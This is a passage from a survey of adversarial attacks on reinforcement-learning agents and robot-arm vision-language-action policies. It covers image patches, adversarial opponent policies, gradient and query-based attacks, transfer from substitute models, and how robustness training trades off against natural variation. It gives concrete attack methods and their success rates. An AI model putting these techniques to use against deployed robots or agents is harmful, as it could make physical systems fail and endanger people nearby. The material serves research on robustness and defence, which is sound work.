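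Learned removal did not always harm the victim more than random removal. Kujur compared the two methods at every budget in Kuhn poker, a smaller game in which the victim has only six information states. With one state attacked, the victim scored −0.21 under learned removal and −0.02 under random removal. With four attacked, it scored −0.28 under learned removal and −0.41 under random removal. The adversary had trained on all six states, and Kujur then kept only the removals the adversary weighted most heavily, so its choice was not optimised for a budget of four.

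These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished policy. The equal-budget tests removed moves while the victim and its opponent were still learning, so the opponent could learn to exploit the gaps. When Kujur removed moves from a Leduc victim that had already finished normal training, the victim scored −0.58, compared with −2.65 when training continued under attack. The main adversary could also see the victim's private card. When the adversary couldn't see the card, the victim still did worse than with random removal, at −1.71 against −0.98.

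### Damage that remains after a patch is gone

A wrong movement changes the scene, so removing an adversarial patch from the camera's view does not put the arm back where it would have been. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (September 2026) measured how much damage remains after the patch disappears. They mainly attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that outputs movements in chunks of eight, each chunk lasting 0.4 seconds. They tested it on two sets of ten simulated tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal.

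The patch covered 5% of the image from each of two cameras. When it stayed in view for the whole episode, it cut the success rate from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. A random pattern of the same size in the same place left the success rate at 80% and 95%, respectively.

To isolate the lasting damage, the researchers paused episodes at the onset of the attack and one, two and five chunks later. They defined onset as the first of two successive checks at which the patch changed the policy's action by more than the random pattern did in 95% of cases. At each pause they saved the simulator's state, removed the patch, and let the unchanged policy continue for the remaining steps. An episode counted as recoverable if the policy then completed the task.

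This method depends on restoring the saved state exactly. The standard LIBERO snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the current observation and some variables that affect the placement and appearance of fixtures. Without them, two runs from the same snapshot could diverge. Wu and colleagues added the missing values and checked that a restored run repeated the original actions and ended at the same step with the same result.

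They also needed to know whether any similar disturbance would have done as much harm, so they ran three matched controls:

- The random pattern blocked the same part of the view, to test the effect of occlusion.
- The deviation-matched control left the view clear but added errors to the actions. The errors were as large as those the patch caused, with a new random direction for each chunk.
- The fixed-direction control added errors of the same size but kept one random direction for the whole episode.

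The table gives the share of episodes that were recoverable. Undisturbed runs, continued from the same points, all succeeded.

| Tasks and time of removal | Adversarial patch | Random pattern | Deviation-matched | Fixed-direction | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 77 |
| LIBERO-Long, one chunk later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 75 |
| LIBERO-Long, two chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
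| LIBERO-Long, five chunks later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 69 |
| LIBERO-Goal, five chunks later | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 89 |

After two seconds of attack on LIBERO-Long, 36.2% of episodes were still recoverable, 50.7 percentage points fewer than under the fixed-direction control (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3 points). The attack left fewer episodes recoverable than the control did on all ten tasks. Occlusion, error size and a persistent direction are therefore not enough to explain the damage.

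The experiment doesn't show what explains the extra harm. The patch pushed the arm in similar directions from one chunk to the next, but both action controls used random directions, and no control repeated the direction of the adversary's own push. The extra harm could come from a steady push in a particularly bad direction, or from pushes that change with the scene.

"Recoverable" here means recoverable within the episode's step limit. No object left the workspace, and every failure was due to the policy running out of steps. Some of the arms might have finished the task with more steps.

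The researchers repeated part of the test on the original OpenVLA, which shares most of its network with OpenVLA-OFT but produces actions differently. After five chunks, recovery was 39.4 points lower with the adversarial patch than with the random pattern. They did not run the two action controls on this model, so the result shows only that occlusion does not fully explain the patch's effect there either.

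Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the policy responds to patched images. They collected states from attacked episodes, choosing those from which the policy would succeed if the patch vanished but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to map the patched image to the action the original policy would choose from a clean one. In the test, new patches stayed in view and they switched the adapter on at a preset time.

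On LIBERO-Long, the policy succeeded in 7.7% of test episodes without the adapter, in 47.4% when the adapter started one chunk after onset, and in 20.5% when it started five chunks after. On LIBERO-Goal, the rates were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%. A delay of 1.6 seconds removed most of the benefit. A real defence would also have to detect the attack, and do so within a second or two to gain much from an adapter like this one.

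A simpler method, fine-tuning on ordinary training images with adversarial patches pasted onto them, did about as well. It gave 48.7% and 21.8% on LIBERO-Long for the same two delays, so the researchers do not claim that their adapter is better. Each run on LIBERO-Long had only 26 eligible episodes. These were all chosen because the original policy could still recover from them, so the percentages do not apply to attacked episodes in general.

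The researchers pasted the patch digitally at a fixed position in each image. A printed patch would change in apparent size and angle as the camera moved, especially if the camera were on the arm's wrist. *One Patch, Many Policies* deals with physical patches associated with particular objects, which is closer to what someone with a printer could do. Wu and colleagues tested one family of attacks in simulation, so it is unknown whether a printed patch would cause the same lasting damage to a real arm.

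### An adversary that can only move its own body

An adversary without access to the victim's camera feed or its available actions can still share a space with it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *Adversarial Policies*, using two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. Each robot observes its own joints and its opponent's. The adversary controls only its own joints, so every observation the victim receives is accurate.

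Because the victim is fixed, the two-player game again becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the adversary. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. The adversaries could play against the victim any number of times but had no access to its weights. Researchers later used the same approach against Go programs that play better than any human.

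The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in contorted positions, and the runner usually collapsed without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. With this masked view, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost 78% of games to the ordinary blocker. The adversary had made the runner fall by using the same information that helped the runner against a normal opponent.

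Strange behaviour alone rarely defeated the runner, as blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. But in a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some of the adversary's success there may have come from behaving unusually rather than from exploiting a particular weakness.

The rules limited the adversary in a sumo game, where falling over means losing. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked well against one of three victims, but it worked less well than an ordinary opponent against the other two. Adversaries did worse still when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values, 15 instead of 24. The four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, and the test did not distinguish between these explanations.

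The researchers then fine-tuned the runner against the adversary. This cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of both opponents reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it, and the ordinary blocker then won 57% of games.

When Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. Fine-tuning thus appears to have stopped the runner from collapsing at the sight of a strange posture, so an adversary had to make physical contact to win, but it did not make the runner hard to beat with a newly trained adversary.

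## What does access to the policy give the adversary?

More access to a policy mainly makes damaging inputs easier to find. An adversary with the weights can calculate in one pass which way to change every pixel. An adversary who can only submit inputs has to estimate that direction from the policy's outputs, often thousands of them. An adversary with neither kind of access has to guess or develop the attack on another model.

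### One step along the gradient

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues took from work on image classifiers. Suppose first that the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and that the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε. The output rises most if the adversary adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but for small changes it often behaves much like one, with the gradient supplying the weights:

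η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, a*))

Here η is the perturbation, a* is the action the policy prefers on the unaltered input x, and J is −log π(a* | x), which grows as that action becomes less likely. Computing η takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of pixels.

The formula needs an output that varies smoothly. One kind of agent in the 2017 tests, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the return from each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the image almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, whether or not the policy is robust. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the estimates into probabilities to calculate the gradient, while the agent still chose actions as before.

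The agents saw four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each number by 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, so an adversary would have to alter the numbers inside the policy's software rather than the image file. Across all the numbers, the changes add up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. The damage was greatest when the adversary concentrated this total in a few pixels. In Pong, one attack of this kind drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

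The 2017 attacks weakened when the gradients came from a substitute policy instead of the victim. But when the attacks changed only a few pixels, even a substitute trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as the victim's own weights in most combinations of game and algorithm. This is probably because the changed pixels can look like a ball, which misleads any agent that follows the ball, whatever its weights.

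### Guessing, watching and copying

An adversary who can alter observations but knows nothing about the policy has to choose the changes at random or by a fixed rule. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much further knowledge adds. Their victims were teams of 3 to 27 agents in 22 simulated tasks, which involved gathering food on a grid, fetching shelves in a warehouse, or fighting battles in the game StarCraft. They compared five attacks under the same limits on the change to each number an agent observes:

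- Random noise requires no knowledge. The researchers tried several distributions and reported the most harmful one at each limit.
- The Hadamard attack also works without reading anything. It adds a pattern of equal positive and negative changes to each agent's observation, with the patterns for any two agents at right angles, so that teammates receive conflicting pictures of the world.
- The Misalign attack requires recorded observations but no actions. A network learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, and the adversary searches for changes that make the predictions as wrong as possible.
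- The imitation attack requires observations paired with actions. The adversary trains a copy of the policy on 5,000 recorded steps and computes gradients from the copy.
- The white-box attack computes gradients from the victim itself.

Knowing the victims' actions often added little. In six of the ten food-gathering tasks, either Hadamard or Misalign did at least as much damage as imitation. Misalign beat imitation at many limits in five of the six StarCraft tasks, and in two of them it came close to the white-box attack. Misalign made a strong attack with only 1,000 recorded steps. Hadamard consistently beat random noise in the food and warehouse tasks but hardly did so in three of the StarCraft tasks.

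Recorded observations also helped the adversary choose which agents to attack. In some tests where it could disturb only part of the team, Andam and colleagues applied the Hadamard patterns either to randomly chosen agents or to those whose observations their network predicted best. Choosing the best-predicted agents lowered the return more than random choice did, by an additional 11.5% of its undisturbed value on average in the food-gathering tasks and about 6% in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks.

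The experiment probably understates the value of more access. The food-gathering agents observe only 15 or 18 numbers, so far more of a random change falls in directions that affect the agent's action than it would on a camera image. The imitation and white-box attacks also made each agent's preferred action less likely but did not target the team's cooperation, which an adversary with the weights could also attack.

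### Attacks prepared on another robot's policy

If no recordings of the victim exist, an adversary can use a public model built for similar work as the substitute. *When Robots Obey the Patch* prepared patches on OpenVLA and tested them on its faster descendant, OpenVLA-OFT. One patch cut the success rate of a version trained on all four sets of LIBERO tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. It cut the average success rate of four versions, each trained on one set, from 97% to 43.5%. A patch prepared on a version of OpenVLA trained with data from real robots was less effective, leaving success rates of 40.25% and 61.5%, respectively.

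Earlier patches aimed to change the substitute's actions. This one aimed to change its features, the internal values that represent the image, because different models may represent images in similar ways. A linear map from the substitute's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the victim's. If such a map holds, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − e

where Δz is the change in the substitute's features, Δg the change in the victim's, σ the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction, and e an allowance for what the map misses. A large enough change in the substitute must then produce a change in the victim. The bound guarantees little if the two models agree in some directions but not others, because σ may then be close to zero. It also concerns features, and a change in features need not make the arm fail.

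*One Patch, Many Policies* tested transfer between less closely related models. The researchers used the weights of a policy called FastWAM to make a 25 cm square patch, which they placed under the object the arm had to handle. The table gives success rates over 400 simulated episodes for whichever of their two patches worked better against FastWAM.

| Victim | No patch | Random pattern | Prepared patch |
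|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, whose weights they used | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| π₀ | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

The prepared patch lowered FastWAM's success rate by 30 percentage points more than the random pattern did, and the other four policies' rates by 37 to 56 points more. The transferred attack therefore added more harm than the white-box one. One reason is that the random pattern had already reduced FastWAM's success rate by a third. Another is that the patch maximised the change in FastWAM's internal values just before the policy produced an action, which is only a proxy for failure.

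The adversary benefited from knowing the task as well as the model. On every policy, success was at least 24 points lower with the patch under the object than with the same patch at the most damaging of three fixed spots on the table.

An adversary who cannot test a patch on the victim beforehand cannot reliably predict how well it will transfer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* against π₀-FAST, a relative of π₀. The arm failed in 26.0% of episodes with the patch in view, compared with 20.8% with an ordinary picture.

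### Estimating a gradient from queries

Query access lets the adversary test input changes on the policy itself. The most direct method is finite differences, in which the adversary raises one input value by a small amount h, submits the image, and measures how much the output changes.

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + heᵢ) − J(x)] / h

Here eᵢ is a change of one unit in the i-th number alone. Estimating one gradient for an image of d numbers takes d + 1 queries, or 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Choosing different small changes does not generally reduce the number of queries, because close to x the output behaves like a weighted sum with d unknown weights, and each query supplies only one equation.

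The adversary may need only a partial estimate of the gradient. If it tries K random directions, the results determine the part of the gradient within those directions. This is the earlier case of partial control with m = K, so near a flat boundary the shortest successful change is about √(d/K) times the minimum. With 2,048 queries on the same image, the factor is 8.6, compared with 388 for a single random direction.

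Structured search does better by choosing directions that are likely to matter, such as varying whole blocks of pixels together or reusing directions that worked on a substitute. If an m-dimensional subspace contains most of the gradient, m + 1 queries recover the gradient almost as well as d + 1 would.

How much the adversary learns also depends on the form of the policy's output. If a game-playing agent returns a probability for each button, almost any change to the image shifts the probabilities slightly, and the adversary can learn from the differences. If the agent returns only the button it would press, most small changes produce the same output and the adversary learns nothing from them, so it has to try larger changes that sometimes flip the choice. A robot arm's action is a list of numbers, so an adversary can measure how close the action is to the movement the adversary wants.

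*Hidden in Plain Sight* presents DURA, an attack that combines structured search with this graded answer. The adversary starts from an ordinary picture and searches through the compressed codes that an image generator uses to represent pictures. At each update, the adversary makes 2,048 random variations of the current code, turns them into patches, pastes these into sample camera frames, and submits the frames to the policy. It then moves the code towards the variations that brought the arm's action closer to a target, such as standing still.

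By the paper's count, 100 updates to one patch require 204,800 queries, which would take nearly six hours at ten queries a second. The number of images may be several times larger, because the attack scores each variation on a batch of frames. Query limits would make such a search slower or more expensive. With access to the weights, the same search reached a high failure rate within minutes on a single processor.

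The table shows the share of simulated episodes that failed, averaged over the four sets of LIBERO tasks. "Picture codes" refers to DURA. "Pixels" refers to an earlier attack that changes the patch directly, either in its original form or adapted to work from queries.

| What the adversary used | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| An ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
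| Queries, searching pixels | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Queries, searching picture codes | 86.0% | 100% |
| Gradients, searching pixels | 99.8% | 58.0% |
| Gradients, searching picture codes | 100% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, the query search over pixels raised the failure rate only 2.8 percentage points above what an ordinary picture caused. In a separate test, the failure rate it caused stayed between 40% and 48% as the number of queries per update rose from 128 to 2,048, while the rate DURA caused rose from 49% to 100%. The 100% exceeds DURA's 86.0% average, so this test probably used tasks that were easier to attack.

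### Training an adversary that can see inside the victim

The adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues learned from play alone, over millions of steps. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let the adversary observe some of the victim's internal values at each step, along with the state of the game. In two-player games, these white-box adversaries did better than black-box ones both early in training and at the end.

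Inspecting the victim can save an adversary effort by supplying information it would otherwise have to infer. The adversary can read the victim's action probabilities instead of learning from experience what the victim's posture or position implies about its next move. The victim's estimate of future reward can also indicate at each step whether the adversary is making progress, long before the game is won or lost.

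The adversary still has to learn by trial and error. It also needs the victim's internal values during the attack, because they are part of its input. The method therefore suits a developer testing a policy before release better than an outsider who once obtained a copy of the weights and now faces the victim in a live game.

### When less access wins

In principle, access to the weights can't weaken an attack, because an adversary who has them can run the policy on any input and use whichever query search works best. But experiments measure only the attacks that someone tried. Against π₀-FAST, the gradient search over pixels caused failure in 58.0% of episodes, while DURA reached 100% using only queries. When the search method stayed the same, gradients did at least as well as queries in every case in the table.

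The same pattern appears in the game Breakout. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents, each trained with a different algorithm. Their method, AAT, trains a network on recorded episodes to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones, aiming to lower the agent's future reward. The table gives the range of average scores across the four agents, which scored between 356 and 427 without an attack.

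| Attack | With the victim's weights | Prepared on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 34–41 | 118–130 |
| PA-AD | 46–66 | 98–124 |
| AAT | 6–8 | 20–28 |

AAT prepared on a substitute did more damage to every victim than the one-step attack did with the victim's own weights. But each of the nine attacks in the study did more damage to all four victims with the weights than through a substitute. The gaps between methods are less certain than the gaps between levels of access. PA-AD lost to a one-step attack, which should not normally happen because PA-AD also plans for future reward, so He and colleagues may not have found its best settings.

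Even with full access and identical limits, white-box attacks can differ greatly in strength. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on DreamerV3, an agent that combines each new image with an internal summary of what it has already seen, as it made a simulated figure walk. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 24 on a scale of 255. One attack changed the agent's action as much as possible at each step. This method had greatly reduced the performance of simulated robots in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but here it cut the return by only 1.84%. A fixed pattern computed in advance cut it by 23.25%, and the paper's own attack cut it by 26.07%.

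Their explanation is that the agent's internal summary dilutes perturbations that vary sharply from frame to frame. They used the weights to collect perturbations that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward. They then extracted 32 main directions from these, searched only within them instead of across the image's full 12,288 dimensions, and smoothed the result over time. An adversary with query access to the same value estimate could in theory find a gradient within the 32 directions from 33 queries, but would have to get the directions elsewhere, perhaps from a substitute.

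The levels of access are not strictly ordered, because an adversary may have one kind of access and lack another. An adversary with stolen weights and no simulator can compute gradients for single frames but cannot practise on whole episodes. The adversaries trained by Gleave and colleagues had no weights but could play as many games as they needed. Access to the weights is more useful for causing one wrong decision, while repeated play is more useful for finding a strategy that works only over many steps.

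## Does training for natural variation protect against an adversary, or the reverse?

Training on noisy or varied conditions usually gives a policy only modest protection against an adversary. Training against an adversary tends to help with random noise, but it can make a policy more sensitive to broad changes such as fog, low contrast or extra brightness.

### Three methods for natural variation

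Data augmentation alters training inputs but keeps the correct answers the same. A robot arm might learn the same movement from a sharp camera image and a blurred copy. The method assumes that the alteration does not change the correct action and that real conditions will vary in much the same way as the training data.

Domain randomisation trains a policy in a simulator whose settings, such as friction, mass or lighting, change at random between episodes. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as enough variation in simulation for the real world to look like one more variant. If p stands for the simulator's settings and D for the distribution they come from, the policy should maximise the average return:

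E[J(π, p)], where p follows the distribution D

A robust Markov decision process replaces this average with a worst case. The designer specifies a set U of plausible dynamics, and the policy should maximise

min J(π, P), over all P in U

Guo and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2005, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and one by Iyengar. In the version that is easiest to solve, the worst dynamics may differ for every state and action, which gives the Bellman equation

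V(s) = maxₐ min over P in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The equation is too pessimistic about a bottle whose weight is unknown but constant, because it lets the weight change at each step in whichever way does the most harm.

Suppose a robot arm can lift a bottle quickly or slowly, and cannot tell whether the bottle is wet. A quick lift always works on a dry bottle but works only 40% of the time on a wet one. A slow lift works 85% of the time on either. If one simulated bottle in ten is wet, domain randomisation produces a policy that uses the quick lift, which succeeds 94% of the time on average. Solving a robust Markov decision process gives the slow lift, because its worst case is 85% rather than 40%. Someone who wets every bottle would reduce the first policy's success rate from 94% to 40% and leave the second's at 85%.

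The robust policy has this protection only because U includes wet bottles. A misleading poster changes what the policy sees rather than how bottles behave. In a standard robust Markov decision process, the policy observes the true state, so this training gives no reason to expect protection against false observations.

The worst-case calculation also requires a simulator or a model of the dynamics. Guo and colleagues point out that vision-language-action models usually learn from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations instead. A disturbed action can take such a policy into situations the recordings do not cover, and it gets no training in recovering from them.

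### Noise training against attacks

Ford and colleagues compared noise training with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from inputs that an attack has altered to mislead it. They tested the classifiers on small colour images with many kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths. For noise training, they drew a new noise level between zero and a maximum σ for each image. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy. "Grainy noise" is the kind a camera produces in dim light.

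| Training | All disturbances | Grainy noise | Strongest loss of contrast | Thickest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |

Mild noise training and adversarial training did equally well on average, but the ordinary classifier did far better than all the other classifiers in fog and at low contrast. Stronger noise training did worse than ordinary training even on average.

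Noise training also made small attacks somewhat less effective, though adversarial training weakened them more. This agrees with the half-space formula, in which a lower error rate in noise means the nearest error is further away. But noise training mainly raised the amount of noise a classifier could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error an attack could find.

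A classifier trained with noise can still make errors on noisy images, and an adversary can look for those errors. One classifier trained with σ up to 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

The protection can also be very narrow. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on larger photographs with added noise, and it correctly labelled 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell to 10% on JPEG-compressed copies of those images, although no adversary was involved and a person can hardly see the difference.

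### Random and deliberate interference with a car

Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with policies that drive a car round a track in the TORCS simulator. Each policy first trained for 550,000 steps. After that, a second agent took over the car for one step after every ten. This agent acted at random for some policies and learned to cause crashes for others.

The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, where values closer to zero are better. A car that gets stuck or damaged incurs a penalty of 2.5. All the drivers combine ten estimates of future reward, and the "cautious" ones also avoid actions on which those estimates disagree.

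| Interference in training | No interference in test | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random, cautious driver | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary, cautious driver | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Random interference in training nearly eliminated crashes in undisturbed driving but helped only slightly against the adversary. Pan and colleagues explain that forcing a crash takes many deliberate actions in one direction. Random interference seldom pushes the car the same way long enough, so the driving policy gets little training in resisting a steady push.

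Training against the adversary also worked better under random interference. The adversary could have chosen any of the random actions, so training against it covered the same kind of disturbance and harder versions of it.

The results against the adversary may overstate the robustness of the drivers that trained with one. Pan and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new adversary against each finished driver, and in the humanoid games of Gleave and colleagues, new adversaries defeated victims that had learned to resist the original one. The driving table also reports best averages without margins of error, so its small differences mean little.

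### Small natural changes in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared natural changes with an optimised attack in five Atari games. The natural changes were rotation, shifting, blur, compression artefacts, and changes in perspective and in brightness and contrast. The attack searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the policy prefer a different action.

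Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a fall to the lowest score in the game). The table shows averages over ten runs for ordinarily trained policies. The brackets contain the angle of rotation and the shift in pixels along each axis.

| Game | Optimised attack | Rotation | Shift | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 1.00 (1.4°) | 0.99 (1, 1) | 0.97 |
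| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.64 (1.6°) | 0.87 (0, 1) | 0.91 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.99 (3°) | 1.00 (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.94 (1.8°) | 0.94 (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.58 (5°) | 0.62 (2, 2) | 0.66 |

Across all six natural changes and five games, the natural change did at least as much damage as the attack in 24 of 30 cases. Many of these differences are smaller than the margins of error. The clearest gap is in JamesBond, where the attack's score of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.23.

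A policy that fails when its image moves by one pixel is fragile, but the table does not show that natural changes are as harmful as the worst possible attack. Korkmaz's attack was designed to change the action at each step, and the new action may sometimes be nearly as good as the old one. An adversary trained to lower the return over the whole episode, like those of Zhang and colleagues, might do more damage.

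Whether a change counts as small also depends on the measure. The natural change was smaller than the attack in 27 of the 30 cases, according to a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. Yet the brightness and contrast change in Riverraid multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns every value below 115 black on a scale of 0 to 255.

### A weak search or a random draw?

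The strengths of the natural changes differ between games, and Korkmaz does not state how they were chosen. Settings such as 1.4°, 1.6° and 1.8° suggest tuning for each game, as do the brightness settings, which add 40 to every pixel value in BankHeist and subtract 260 in TimePilot.

If the strengths were chosen by trying several and keeping those that lowered the score, the procedure was a search with query access, though a weak one, because it adjusted only one or two numbers per game and used no gradients. Even a weak search is much more likely than a single random draw to find a damaging perturbation. If one rotation in 20 ruins a policy, someone who tries 60 random rotations has a 95% chance of finding one that does, compared with 5% for a single draw.

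The table is therefore good evidence that simple changes can ruin these policies, and that an adversary might find those changes without access to the weights. It doesn't show how much a policy would lose on average under rotations or shifts that arise by chance. To measure that, a tester needs to fix the distribution of changes before seeing any scores. For example, *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a study of robot policies, generated every starting position and disturbance setting before testing any policy, and used the same ones for all of them.

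The choice of test tasks can also introduce selection. *LIBERO-Plus* started with 14,000 altered robot tasks, removed those that all or most of its baseline policies could solve, and balanced the types of disturbance, leaving 10,030 tasks. The effect appears modest. One policy's success rate fell from 59.7% to 56.4% under camera changes and rose from 85.8% to 88.7% under altered lighting. Still, the final tasks were chosen partly for difficulty, so the scores don't measure the average difficulty of the original variations.

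### When adversarial training makes a policy more fragile

Korkmaz then tested two kinds of adversarially trained policy, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, in BankHeist and Pong. SA-DDQN came from Zhang and colleagues' work on false observations. RADIAL uses calculated bounds on how far a perturbation can change the policy's estimates of future reward.

At the strengths in the earlier comparison, nearly all the policies collapsed, so most of the results don't show which training method is better. The clearest exception favoured adversarial training. In BankHeist, blur caused damage of 0.98 to the ordinary policy but only 0.003 to SA-DDQN. RADIAL did no better than the ordinary policy, also with damage of 0.98.

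The evidence that adversarially trained policies are more fragile comes from a further test in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained policy fail almost completely but barely reduced the ordinary policy's performance. Because this test covers a range of strengths, its result depends less on how the original strengths were chosen.

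*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) offers a possible reason. It examined the smallest changes that altered a policy's preferred action, and found that they contained more fine detail for ordinary policies than for SA-DDQN policies, where they shifted towards broad patterns that vary slowly across the image. A uniform change in brightness is the broadest such pattern, and changes in fog and contrast are also broad, so the explanation also fits the losses that Ford and colleagues found in classifiers.

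A simple model shows how training can produce this trade-off. Suppose a policy computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with a weight of +0.01 for half of them and −0.01 for the other half, and changes its action when the sum moves by 50. The table compares the policy's sensitivity to three kinds of change, where w stands for the weights.

| Change | Effect on the total | Before adversarial training | After |
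|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of up to ε per pixel | ε Σ\|wᵢ\| | 100ε | 10ε |
| Independent noise of standard deviation σ | σ√(Σwᵢ²), typically | σ | 0.32σ |
| Extra brightness β on every pixel | β \|Σwᵢ\| | 0 | 10β |

In the "after" column, training has removed all the weights except 1,000 positive ones. An adversary has to change each pixel by 5 instead of 0.5, and noise has about a third of its former effect. But no negative weights remain to cancel the positive ones, so brightening every pixel by 5 changes the action, whereas brightening had no effect before.

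This loss can only occur with changes larger than the budget used in training. A policy that withstands every change of up to ε per pixel also withstands a brightness increase of up to ε, because the adversary could have made that same change. The SA-DDQN policies were trained against changes of up to 1 on a scale of 255, while the harmful brightness changes started at about 3.

The budget also matters for classifiers of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained classifier in Ford and colleagues' tests appears to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Under pepper noise, which resets random pixels to an extreme value, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier really was more robust to small attacks, so a loss of accuracy in noise does not prove that a defence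 has failed.

### Robot policies

Recent work on robot arms gives the clearest evidence on how far protection extends beyond the disturbances used in training. Guo and colleagues gave the π₀ policy extra training in several ways and tested it under 17 disturbances. One version used random disturbances to the policy's inputs, which the team treats as domain randomisation. Another used only worst-case action noise, which consists of small errors in the demonstrated movements, chosen using gradients to damage the training objective as much as possible. Their full method, RobustVLA, combined this noise with input disturbances and concentrated on those that currently caused the largest training errors. The table gives success rates in simulation.

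| Disturbance in the test | No extra training | Random input disturbances | Worst-case action noise | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error in actions | 23.0% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 85.9% | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 92.7% |
| External force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 76.6% |

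Training on worst-case action noise almost doubled the success rate when the actions had a constant error, but lowered it by 9 points when the camera image was rotated and by 11 when it was shifted. Training a policy with noise only in its actions can therefore make it more robust to action errors but less robust to image changes.

Training with random input disturbances improved performance under rotation but slightly lowered average performance. Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances. RobustVLA did much better, but its training had included most of the test disturbances. Its gain under external forces, which were not in its training, was only 3.7 points. The main tests included no attack optimised against the finished policy, so they do not show how well RobustVLA would resist one.

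*LIBERO-Plus* reports a more successful use of varied training data. The study replayed recorded actions in altered scenes, kept more than 20,000 runs that still succeeded, and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting position for the arm, which the training data did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

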